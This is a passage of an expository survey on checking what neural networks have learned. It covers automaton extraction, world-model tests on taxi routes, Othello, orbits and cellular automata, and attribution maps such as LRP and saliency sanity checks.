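Suppose the proposed automaton has separate states for "(" and "((", but the network's vectors for both strings are in the same block. Adding a closing bracket separates the two states, since the automaton accepts "()" and rejects "(()". If the network accepts both strings, then "(()" is a counterexample to the automaton. If the network accepts only "()", it distinguishes "(" from "((", so the block needs splitting.

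Each split normally adds one block, but the first split divides the vectors along up to ten dimensions, because otherwise the check can accept a very small, wrong automaton. For the same reason, the team gives the teacher one accepted and one rejected string to try at every equivalence query.

Every counterexample from this method is genuine, because the network has classified the string. Every state in the extracted automaton also reflects a real difference in the network's classifications. However, passing the check shows only that the automaton matches the blocks. The network may still differ from the automaton on strings that the search never reached.

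The method worked well on small regular languages. The Tomita grammars are seven standard test languages over the symbols 0 and 1, such as all strings that don't contain "000", and their automata have at most five states. Weiss and colleagues trained one network on each language and extracted the correct automaton from all seven networks, each in under 2 seconds. They then trained 54 networks on randomly generated languages with three or five symbols and automata of five or ten states. The method extracted exactly the intended automaton from 36 of these networks. For one network, it stopped too early and accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

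An older method by Omlin and Giles starts by dividing every dimension of the state vector into equal intervals. Even two intervals per dimension create 2⁵⁰ blocks for a vector of 50 numbers. On networks trained on ten-state languages, the method had not finished after 1,000 seconds and often had more than 60,000 states.

### Balanced brackets and email addresses

Weiss and colleagues also trained networks on a language that isn't regular, balanced brackets with the letters a to z scattered among them (28 symbols in all). One network correctly classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings, which had brackets nested up to 11 deep.

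The first counterexample was "))", as in the worked example, and it led to an automaton that was correct up to depth 1. The shortest string on which that automaton and the network differed was "(())". Adding it to the observation table created a state for depth 2, and the next counterexample was "((()))". Each counterexample raised the depth by one, up to depth 8. If the network had matched brackets perfectly at every depth, this process could have continued forever.

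Then, after searching for about 11 seconds, the method found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. The next automaton behaved somewhat like a bracket matcher but was no longer correct up to any fixed depth. Weiss and colleagues conclude that the network had fitted accidental features of its training data instead of learning the intended language.

When they used random strings to answer the equivalence queries instead, they found two counterexamples in 400 seconds and got no further than depth 2. The resulting automaton agreed with the network on 87.12% of the training strings, compared with 99.98% for the automaton from the guided search. Neither counterexample exposed a mistake by the network.

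A counterexample in this procedure is a string on which the network differs from the proposed automaton, and the network may be right. To find the network's errors, someone has to compare its answers with the intended function. The email network, for example, had learned to recognise simple addresses over 38 symbols and was right on all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings. The guided search produced seven counterexamples, each within about eight seconds. The network correctly rejected four of them but accepted the other three, "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", which have no @ sign.

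As mentioned earlier, 400 seconds of random sampling found nothing new for this network. There are about 3 billion six-symbol strings over that alphabet, and the sampler tried at most 1,000 strings of each length. Most random strings look nothing like an address, so both the network and a very crude automaton reject them.

L* can also propose exactly the intended automaton for a network that computes something else. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to accept strings with one or more 1s, then 2s, and so on up to 5s, with letters scattered among them. The network classified all 20,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. L* proposed the correct automaton after 9.5 seconds. After another 85 seconds, the check found that the network accepted "aca11", which has no 2, 3, 4 or 5. An engineer who had stopped the search a minute earlier would have wrongly concluded that the network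 had learned the intended rule.

After 400 seconds, the automaton extracted from this network had grown to 118 states. It agreed with the network on every training string, but so did the intended automaton, because the network had made no mistakes on them, so the training set couldn't distinguish the two automata.

Extraction was harder for the email network. L* proposed an automaton with 134 states after 178 seconds, and the next round of refinement reached the time limit. The automaton's accuracy on the training set was close to random, although the intended rule matched the network on all 40,000 strings. L* is designed to reproduce every answer exactly, so it can't ignore a few exceptions in favor of a simple rule that is nearly always right. When a network has many irregular exceptions, the automaton grows quickly and may describe the network badly until it covers a large number of them.

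A timeout is still informative, because each extra state reflects a real difference in the network's answers. Weiss and colleagues used the method to identify badly trained networks. In many networks with 100% training and test accuracy, they found many simple strings that the network misclassified. However, the method produces a short, readable description only if the network behaves much like a small automaton.

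### Extraction from transformers

Most current language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to combine information from all the symbols they have read. They don't pass a single state vector from one symbol to the next, so it is less clear which internal states to divide into blocks.

In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) trained a recurrent network to imitate a transformer, then extracted an automaton from the recurrent network. They tested this on BERT-type transformers trained on 16 regular languages with one or two symbols. For eight languages, the automaton and the transformer agreed on every string in the dataset. For four languages that the transformer had failed to learn, they agreed on only 69% to 76% of strings. When a transformer generalised badly, the extracted automaton could have around 30 states, although the intended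 automata typically had fewer than 10.

The transformer also failed to learn parity, the language of strings with an odd number of 1s. It was right only 50.1% of the time, but the extracted automaton matched 99.6% of the transformer's answers. So an extracted automaton can describe the learned function accurately even when that function is wrong.

Adriaensen and Maene did not use the intermediate network. They argue that a transformer that has learned a regular language must compute something equivalent to the automaton's state before it answers, so they divided up the activations just before the final output. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) offers some support using a different method. It inspected GPT-2 models trained on state-tracking tasks and found neurons that could be sorted by the transition rules of an automaton.

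Adriaensen and Maene trained small one-layer transformers, three on each of seven languages over 0 and 1. Each transformer had to predict the automaton's state after every symbol. The training strings had 32 symbols and the test strings had 100. In 19 of the 21 cases, the extracted machine was exactly the intended one, and extraction took at most 0.3 seconds. The other two extractions ran out of time after 30 seconds.

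The parity results show why this needs caution. The method extracted the correct parity automaton from two of the three transformers, but on average the three made their first mistake after about 17 symbols. On the last ten positions of the 100-symbol strings, they were right only 46% of the time, no better than guessing. The search covers short strings first and apparently ended before reaching the mistakes.

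A transformer can match an automaton exactly on strings up to some length and fail on longer ones. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that, for any finite automaton and any maximum length, some transformer gives the automaton's answer on every string up to that length. The number of layers in this construction grows with the logarithm of the maximum length, and the proof does not cover longer strings.

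Extraction also exposed a flaw in how researchers score such networks. When Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on strings that belong to the language, the transformers didn't learn the Failed state, because no training string reached it. For the language of strings made only of 1s, the transformers got none of the last ten positions right on a test that included other strings. The extracted machines matched the transformers' answers perfectly and had no Failed state.

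A common measure, sequence accuracy, can miss this error. In tests that use it, the network marks which symbols may come next at each step, and the scorer rejects a string at the first symbol the network marked as invalid. The network's outputs after that point don't affect the score, so a network can get a perfect score without having learned that a string stays invalid after an invalid symbol.

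Some recent work goes beyond regular languages. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, extract grammars that can describe nesting of any depth. They answer equivalence queries by random sampling, so they need only the network's yes-or-no answers. For the i-th equivalence query, the number of samples is

n = (1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i × ln 2)

where ε is the rate of disagreement they are willing to miss and δ is the chance of accepting an automaton that is worse than that. With both set to 5%, the first check takes 74 samples. Like the bounds on test error, this guarantee applies only to the distribution that the samples come from, in this case random trees that represent strings.

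Da Silva and Yovine applied the method to a transformer that another researcher had trained on balanced brackets, with only the two bracket symbols. The standard version of the algorithm produced the correct grammar after 136 membership queries. But this version assumes that the network rejects every string whose brackets don't match, and records "no" for those strings without running the network. When they changed the algorithm to run the network on these strings, the network accepted 9,535 of 12,001. The algorithm chose the strings as it ran, so this proportion isn't an estimate of the network's error rate. But it does show that the correct grammar came partly from the algorithm's assumption and partly from the network's behaviour.

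Larger alphabets also make extraction harder, because the observation table needs a row for each state followed by each symbol. A table with 10 states and 10 columns has 300 cells for two symbols and 2,900 for 28. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would have about 5 million.

Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning*, made the problem smaller by restricting what the language model GPT-2 could write. They extracted probabilistic automata, which assign a probability to each possible next symbol, and compared 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1 from each automaton with 10,000 from GPT-2. When GPT-2 could use only the ten digits, statistical tests found no significant difference between the two sets. With all 994 of its numeric tokens allowed, the two sets still matched when sorted into ten ranges, but not when sorted into twenty. Both experiments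 covered only numbers between 0 and 1, a narrow type of output.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for approximating a one-layer transformer with a weighted automaton, whose transitions carry numbers. The method joins every pair of strings up to a maximum length and records the network's output on each result in a table. With 28 symbols and a maximum length of five, there are about 18 million strings, so the table has about 3 × 10¹⁴ entries. The team has not run the method on real transformers because it takes too much computation. They expect a similar trade-off between accuracy and computing time for any method that tries to capture a transformer's output probabilities over a realistic vocabulary, but they don't prove this.

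## Does accurate prediction show that a network has learned the system it predicts?

Extracting an automaton takes too much computation when the vocabulary is large. But sometimes researchers already know the system that produced the training data, such as the rules of a board game or the streets of a city, and can compare the network with it directly. They call this system, a set of states and rules that generates the data, a world model. A network trained to predict the next move in a game is given only the moves, not the board or the rules. It may predict moves accurately without having learned the board or the rules.

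A common check is how often the network's top prediction for the next step is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple game to show why a high score on this check is weak evidence that the network has learned the system. In the game, cumulative Connect-4, two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns and n rows until it is full. A move is legal if its column still has room, so the state of the game is the number of discs in each column.

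Suppose a model ignores the game and picks one of the seven columns at random. Each column can hold from 0 to n discs, so there are (n + 1)⁷ states, and in n⁷ of them no column is full. With 1,000 rows, the share of states with no full column is

(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 99.3%

Every guess is legal in these states, so the model predicts a legal move in over 99% of states without using any information about the board.

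Vafa and colleagues prove that if a model allows exactly the legal next steps after every possible sequence, it also allows exactly the legal sequences of every length. But real tests use only a sample of sequences, and a model that is nearly perfect at the next step can still be far from the right system. The paper gives an example of two Connect-4 boards that have the same legal next moves but take at least four more moves to tell apart. Some sequences of 29 moves are legal on both.

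### The compression and distinction tests

By the Myhill-Nerode theorem from the previous section, two sequences lead to the same state of the smallest finite automaton exactly when they have the same legal continuations. So if they lead to different states, some continuation is legal after one but not the other.

That continuation may be longer than one symbol. After "(" and after "(((", either bracket can come next, so a network that confused depth 1 with depth 3 would pass any test of the next symbol. The continuation "))" distinguishes the two depths because it is legal at depth 3 but closes one bracket too many at depth 1.

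Vafa and colleagues derive one test from each half of the theorem:

- Compression: choose a state and two different sequences that lead to it. The model should allow the same continuations after both.
- Distinction: choose two different states and a sequence that leads to each. The model should allow some continuations after one sequence but not after the other, and they should be the right ones.

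The distinction metric uses the boundary between two states, which is the set of shortest continuations that are legal from the first state but not from the second. The model's boundary is the set of shortest continuations that it allows after a sequence leading to the first state but not after a sequence leading to the second. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model also treats as legal only after the first sequence. Precision is the share of the model's boundary that is in fact legal only after the first sequence.

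In the compression test, both sequences lead to the same state, so the true boundary is empty. A pair of sequences scores 1 if the model's boundary is also empty and 0 otherwise. The random Connect-4 player allows every move after every sequence, so it passes every compression test but has a distinction recall of zero. Neither test is therefore enough alone.

Language models give almost every token some probability, so the team counted a token as allowed if its probability was above 1%. There were far too many continuations to try them all, so for each compression test they sampled 30 from the model after one sequence and checked whether the model also allowed all 30 after the other sequence.

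### Taxi routes in Manhattan

The main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and the start and end points of real taxi rides. Vafa and colleagues turned each ride into a sequence that gives the origin, the destination and then turn-by-turn directions, such as "north" or "southeast". They built three training sets. The first used the shortest route for each ride (120 million tokens). The second used the shortest routes on maps with randomly altered street lengths, to imitate traffic (1.7 billion tokens). The third used random walks through the streets (4.7 billion tokens).

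They trained transformers with 89.3 million and 1.5 billion parameters on each set and chose the size that did better on held-out data. They kept the smaller network for the shortest routes and the larger one for the other two sets. No origin-destination pair appeared in both the training and test data.

By ordinary standards, the networks did very well. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible. A location probe, a small model trained to read the current intersection from the network's activations, was right at least 91% of the time. The results on the new tests were much worse:

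| Training routes | Legal next turn | Location probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The figures for legal turns are rounded, and no network was perfect. When the team compared only single next turns, the random-walk network's compression precision was 1.00, so that test alone would have missed the problem. Precision fell to 0.50 when the team compared full-length continuations.

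Compression precision is a strict measure, because a single mismatch across 30 continuations makes a pair score zero. If each continuation has 50 turns, a pair involves 1,500 turns, and a mismatch at about 1 turn in 2,200 lowers the overall score to 0.50. A network with a mostly correct map could therefore score low because of occasional errors.

The team checked this possibility by reconstructing a map from each network's routes. Their algorithm keeps the real intersections and uses real streets wherever a route follows them. When a route makes an impossible turn, the algorithm adds the false street that makes as much of the remaining route valid as possible. The random-walk network's map contained many streets that pointed in impossible directions or passed over other streets. For comparison, the team inserted random errors into correct routes at the network's error rate. The map reconstructed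 from those routes was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone do not explain the network's map.

In a more practical test, Vafa and colleagues forced the networks to take detours. At each step, with a probability of 1%, they replaced the network's turn with a randomly chosen legal one. They always left a route to the destination, so a driver with a map could recover. The fraction of valid routes fell from 0.99 to 0.69 for the network trained on shortest routes and from 0.96 to 0.52 for the one trained on altered lengths. It stayed at 0.99 for the network trained on random walks.

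The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly 32% of them would include at least one. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, so most detours seem to have made the network fail.

The random-walk network had more parameters and more data than the network trained on shortest routes, but size alone doesn't explain its advantage, because the network trained on altered lengths had the same 1.5 billion parameters and also failed. The advantage more likely comes from the training routes, since random walks approach each intersection in many ways, while shortest routes rarely show what to do after a wrong turn. The random-walk network also handled detours well despite failing half of its compression tests, so a poor compression score alone doesn't predict failure on a particular task.

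### Othello and seating puzzles

Othello gave a similar contrast. In this game, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and different orders of moves can lead to the same position. Li and colleagues had trained two transformers to predict moves, one on championship games and one on synthetic games. Both did about equally well on legal next moves and on a probe for the board. Vafa and colleagues found that they were very different on the new tests:

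| Training games | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games with 1% detours | Valid games with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Both networks produced valid games every time when there were no detours. Training a network to predict can therefore lead it to learn something very close to the true states of a game. Whether it does depends partly on how much of the game the training sequences cover, and good players avoid most legal positions.

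The team also tested large language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. The state is the set of seating arrangements still possible after the clues so far. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression precision was 0.21. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. These models are now old. The test also used their written answers rather than token probabilities, so it measures how consistently they reason as well as how they represent the puzzle.

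### Inductive bias probes

The compression and distinction tests examine a finished network on the task it learned in training. Engineers more often want to adapt a network to new tasks, in the hope that it has learned something general. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, therefore look at what a network learns next. Their method, the inductive bias probe, works as follows:

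- Choose a candidate world model, which assigns a state to every input. For Othello, the state is the board after a sequence of moves.
- Make a small dataset in which the output depends only on the state. For example, give each board a random label of 0 or 1, so that any two sequences leading to the same board have the same label.
- Fine-tune the network on this dataset and record its predictions on other inputs.
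- Repeat with new random labels, starting from the original network each time, and compare the predictions across all the datasets.

A random label for one board says nothing about the label for another, so there may be no right answer for a board missing from the small dataset. The method measures consistency instead. A network that generalises by state should give the same prediction for two inputs in the same state, and should often give different predictions for inputs in different states:

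respecting state = P(same prediction, given the same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction, given different states)

Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. As with compression and distinction, both are necessary, because a network that predicts 1 for every input respects state perfectly but does not distinguish one state from another.

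In the simplest experiment, a token moves left, moves right or stays still on a line with five positions. A transformer trained on these sequences always predicted a legal next step. The team then fine-tuned it on 100 examples, so it saw each position's label many times. It scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it, while an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, the transformer's top move was legal 99.9% of the time, but it scored 0.70 and 0.62.

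The team suggests that the networks group together states with the same legal next steps. The three middle positions on the line all allow the same steps, and many different Othello boards allow the same moves. The transformer was worse at distinguishing two boards if they had the same legal moves (0.46) than if they didn't (0.62), and the other four types of network showed the same pattern. When the team fine-tuned a network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had the right legal moves. Such a network has learned enough about the board to do well on the next-move test, but it may not have learned the rest of the board.

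### Orbits and the law of gravity

The same paper's best-known experiment concerns planets. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained those ellipses with a law that also applies to many other problems. The force between two bodies of masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

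where G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler could also have learned something like Newton's law.

They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, for a total of 20 billion tokens in the dataset. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next token. Its predictions of position on held-out solar systems had an R² above 0.9999.

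The transformer predicted orbits very well. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating a planet's last position, and it stayed accurate 100 steps ahead. Its high R² is less impressive than it looks, because planets move little between most observations. Based on the errors the paper reports, repeating the last position would give an R² of about 0.998, measured against each orbit's average position.

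The team fine-tuned the network to predict the forces on the planets of our solar system, supplying the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on force magnitudes from about 10,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. They ran it on five random samples of 1,000 predictions and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they gave a simple comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

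Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample, but their experiment shows only that its predictions didn't follow Newton's law. All five samples came from the predictions of one fine-tuned network on one test set. If those predictions were just inaccurate, symbolic regression could fit a different formula to the errors in each sample, and the five formulas wouldn't be evidence of how many rules the network used.

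The comparison model also had an advantage. A small planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so no network could infer that mass from positions alone. The team partly allowed for this by including the true force at two points of every test orbit in the fine-tuning data, which is enough in principle to determine the product of the masses. They trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. The formula from that network, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was also wrong.

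### A reply from Liu and colleagues

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the failure came from how the team presented the data and the length of history the transformer could use, and they propose three changes.

The first concerns the coordinate tokens. Each of the 7,000 tokens starts with a random list of numbers, so two neighbouring positions initially have no more in common than two distant ones, and the network has to learn their order from the data. Liu and colleagues found that in the original network, the best linear prediction of a coordinate from its token had an R² of only 0.86. A network can't calculate a force that depends on the square of a distance if it represents that distance only roughly.

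They studied this problem on a simpler task, predicting sine waves. If V is the number of different tokens and D the number of tokens in the training data, the part of the position that the linear reading missed followed the formula

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of intervals therefore multiplies the missing part by about 2.5, and it takes about 2.2 times as much data to make up for it. Fewer intervals make the order easier to learn but the positions less precise. Entering the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead makes nearby positions similar from the start.

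Vafa and colleagues had tried representing positions as ordinary numbers and found that this worked less well than using tokens. Liu and colleagues attribute this to small errors that build up when the network predicts from its own earlier predictions. Their second change is to add random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learns to handle these errors. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than tokens at every size of training set they tried.

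These two changes improved the predictions, but the force was still only partly readable from the network's activations. The third change was to let the transformer see just the last two positions instead of 100. Over a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

so two positions are enough, and the only part that the network has to work out is the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. Liu and colleagues then used linear probes to look for the force and for the parameters of the ellipse. The table gives approximate values of R²:

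| Positions visible | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The reply calls the network with the short history Newtonian and the one with the long history Keplerian. It shows that a standard transformer can learn to represent forces from positions alone, so the original result does not establish a general limit of transformers or of learning by prediction. It also plausibly attributes that result to the original network's lack of a precise map of positions.

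However, the equation above nearly guarantees the result for the short history, because any network that predicts the next position accurately from two earlier ones must compute something equivalent to the acceleration. The researchers also chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law, and scientists studying an unknown system would not have that guidance.

In their reply, Liu and colleagues did not repeat the test that the original network failed, which involved fine-tuning it to predict forces on new orbits. They instead used linear probes, which show that one can read a quantity from the activations. Their simulated sun always had the same mass, so their results don't show whether a network would learn how force depends on mass. They acknowledge that they simplified the time intervals and that a network doesn't necessarily produce Newton's equations just because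 its activations contain the force.

Their results strengthen the case against relying on accuracy. The networks given longer histories predicted orbits better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two points. Selecting the network with the lowest error would therefore have picked the Keplerian one.

### Cellular automata

Planets have continuous positions, so some prediction error is inevitable. In a cellular automaton, every cell of a grid is black or white and a fixed rule determines the next frame, so a prediction can be required to match exactly. Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, used 8-by-8 grids whose edges wrap around. (Liu also led the reply about orbits.) Each rule gives a cell's next colour for every combination of its current colour and the number of its eight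 neighbours that are black, from 0 to 8. That makes 18 combinations and 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible rules, including the well-known Game of Life.

The networks saw eight frames and had to predict the next eight. In the main test the rule was one that they had not met in training, so they had to infer it from the frames they saw. Guo and Liu counted a prediction as correct only if all 512 cells in the eight new frames were right. If a network gets 99.9% of cells right and its errors are independent, the chance of a correct sequence is

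0.999^512 ≈ 0.60

so about 40% of sequences would contain a mistake. An image network with 96.3% of cells right completed 18.9% of sequences. That is far more than independent errors would allow (about 4 in a billion), so its mistakes must have been concentrated in some of the sequences. The cell accuracy alone would not have shown this either.

The same network design was right every time when trained only on the Game of Life. When trained on many rules, it completed only 22.6% of new sequences from those rules, hardly more than from unfamiliar ones. Its main difficulty was therefore identifying which rule applied rather than applying it.

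To find the rule, a network has to match each combination with what followed it one frame later. Guo and Liu put both pieces of information in one place by attaching the relevant neighbourhood from the previous frame to each input token. This raised a small transformer's success rate on unfamiliar rules from 25.8% to 99.9%. The unmodified transformer had access to the same frames but had not learned to combine them reliably.

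A network can achieve even an exact result of this kind by looking up examples. In a harder test, the observed frames never showed one of the combinations that the network needed, so it had to infer the outcome from a related combination, using a regularity that held for all the rules in training. One tiny transformer that got every sequence right in the main test scored 42.2% on the harder one.

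### Learning rules and memorising transitions

Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, tried to distinguish learning a rule from memorising examples of it. They used ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games whose rules players have to discover. Most of the screen stays the same from one frame to the next, so copying the last frame predicts 98.8% of cells correctly. The team therefore read 69 rules from the programs of 20 games, such as "this tile rotates whatever lands on it", and scored each prediction only on the cells that a rule changed.

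The network had 35 million parameters and was trained on recordings of other games before it was tested on the new one. With its weights fixed, it predicted 18.4% of the changed cells correctly. When it updated its weights after every step of the new game, it predicted 69.1% correctly. A program that looked up what had followed the same local pattern earlier in the game predicted 32.9% correctly, so a simple table of past transitions doesn't account for most of the gain.

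In a more direct test, Onoda and colleagues let the network learn from one recording of a game, then stopped the updates and tested it on other recordings. They separated actions it had already seen in the same place from new ones. After a rule had occurred ten to nineteen times, accuracy on new actions reached about 80% for key presses and 70% for clicks. Memorising transitions alone would have raised accuracy only on the familiar actions. Accuracy was still higher for key presses the network had seen, so it had also learned some of the particular examples.

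What the network learned also had limits. On the next level of a game, its accuracy for clicks was only about 40%. Once it had learned how an object moves, it tended to predict that the object would pass through a wall. It had learned a rule for movement that applied to new places, but not that a move can be blocked. The first time something blocked a move, it correctly predicted no change for only 58% of the cells that should have stayed the same, compared with 89% before it had learned the game.

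### Missing knowledge or poor fine-tuning?

When a network does badly on a new task after fine-tuning, it may lack the relevant knowledge, or the fine-tuning may have failed to make use of knowledge the network already had.

Vafa and colleagues varied the amount of fine-tuning to see whether it explained their Othello results. Increasing the number of training steps from 10 to 500 barely changed the transformer's scores, so stopping too early doesn't explain why they were poor. Increasing the number of examples from 10 to 500 made the transformer better at distinguishing boards (from 0.36 to 0.85) but worse at giving the same prediction for the same board (from 0.86 to 0.58). These tests were all variations on one procedure, and another might have worked better.

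The same paper contains evidence that training on legal moves taught the Othello transformer more about the board than its probe scores suggest. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to identify which colour had more discs on the board, and its accuracy was 95.6%, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that started from random weights. Yet on the inductive bias probe it scored no better than the untrained transformer for respecting state (0.70 and 0.71) and worse for distinguishing it (0.62 and 0.84). A network can therefore score low on the probe and still have learned something about the state. Across the types of network, however, better probe scores went with better transfer to similar tasks.

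The team also gave three large language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and ten values of the force on it, without saying that the values were forces, and asked them to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor, and symbolic regression didn't recover Newton's law from any model's output. The law was certainly in the models' training text, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied, rather than failing to learn it.

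Guo and Liu provide the clearest evidence that a network can contain knowledge it doesn't use. They trained a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps, to generate frames of the Game of Life. With the same weights, the model completed 42.2% of sequences when it generated all eight frames together and 99.9% when it finished each frame before starting the next. Anyone who tested only the first method would have concluded that the model hadn't learned the game's rule.

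Accuracy also depends on how the weights are updated. In Onoda and colleagues' experiments, updating only the last two blocks instead of the whole network lowered accuracy by 4.6 points. Updating after every fifth step instead of every step lowered accuracy by 10.5 points over the first four times a rule recurred. The network started from the same pre-trained weights in every case.

A failed transfer test therefore shows that a network doesn't generalise in the intended way under one particular procedure. That may be all an engineer who plans to use the procedure needs to know. To show that the network lacks the knowledge, researchers would also need to see the same procedure succeed on a network known to have it. The comparison model in the orbit experiment doesn't meet this standard, because it received the masses and velocities directly and did not have to extract them from a transformer's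 weights.

Better-designed tests can also narrow down why a network failed. In *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence*, Xiao, Bao and colleagues (2026) show a network a short video in which objects collide according to a rule that was rare in its training data. The network then has to predict a different collision under the same rule. They compare its prediction with two simulated outcomes from the same starting point, one under the rare rule and one under a common rule. A large error alone could mean that the video was unclear or that the network can't predict collisions. If the prediction is close to the outcome under the common rule, the network can predict collisions but has applied the wrong rule.

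## What do attribution maps and probes show about what was learned?

A network may fail a transfer test despite containing the knowledge it needs, or pass by using a shortcut, so researchers also look at how it produces its output. Attribution scores each part of the input for its contribution to the output. Probing tries to read a chosen property, such as the position of a disc on a board, from the network's activations. Both take much less work than recovering the whole algorithm.

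For a photograph, researchers usually score each pixel and display the scores as a heatmap called an attribution map or saliency map. The simplest score is the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the pixel became slightly brighter.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used a method that divides up the output itself. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it back through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Suppose a neuron has two inputs and has received a relevance R from the layer above. Each input contributes its value times its weight, z₁ or z₂, and the first input receives

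R₁ = R × z₁ / (z₁ + z₂)

If a neuron's inputs are 2 and 1 and their weights are 3 and 2, the inputs contribute 6 and 2. A relevance of 4 therefore splits in the same proportion, into 3 and 1. An input that feeds several neurons adds up the relevance it receives from each. Each step preserves the total relevance, so the pixel scores add up to the output. If the neuron is active, its gradient with respect to the inputs is 3 and 2, whatever their values.

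The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 6 and −5.9, the same relevance of 4 splits into 240 and −236. Researchers therefore use variants. For their image network, Lapuschkin and colleagues chose one that handles positive and negative contributions separately, which gives scores of 8 and −4. Both pairs add up to 4, so the requirement that scores sum to the output doesn't determine which is right. Two maps of the same decision can differ because they were made with different rules.

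### The source tag on horse photographs

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network pretrained on ImageNet, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that isn't a neural network. The researchers measured average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the photographs that contain an object above those that don't. Over all 20 kinds of object, the neural network was clearly better, at 72.12% against 59.99%, but on horses the two were almost equal, at 81.60% and 80.45%.

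In the LRP maps for horse photographs, the neural network's maps highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag there naming their source, and researchers had used the collection for years without noticing the tags.

The team then removed the tag from a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When the team pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier classified it as a horse. These edits are a contrastive test like those described earlier. The map showed the team what to edit, and the edits are the direct evidence that the tag changes the Fisher vector classifier's output.

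The tag can't account for the whole score, because four out of five horse photographs don't have one. To find the classifier's other rules, Lapuschkin and colleagues examined the maps for the whole collection:

- Calculate an LRP map for every photograph of one kind of object.
- Shrink the maps to the same small size.
- Group similar maps with a clustering algorithm.
- Look at a few examples from each clearly separate group.

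The attribution maps for horses formed four groups. The classifier used the horse and rider in one group, and hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding in another. In the remaining two, it used the tag, with upright photographs in one group and wide photographs in the other.

Clustering also exposed a shortcut in the neural network. The network accepts only square images, so engineers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at their edges. Around aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The team had missed this shortcut when they looked through maps for all 20 kinds of object by eye.

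### Randomising the weights

An attribution map can look convincing without containing any information about the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) point out that an edge detector, which uses no trained network, produces images similar to some attribution maps. They propose replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, starting from the output layer and working back, and comparing the maps before and after. If a map hardly changes, it can't be describing what the network learned.

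The maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which works from the last convolutional layer, changed a great deal when layers were randomized. Guided BackProp, which sets negative values to zero as it passes gradients back, gave almost the same map however many layers were random. When the gradient was multiplied by the input, the signs of the scores almost immediately became unrelated to those in the original map, but a person could still make out the bird in the photograph after several blocks of layers had been randomized.

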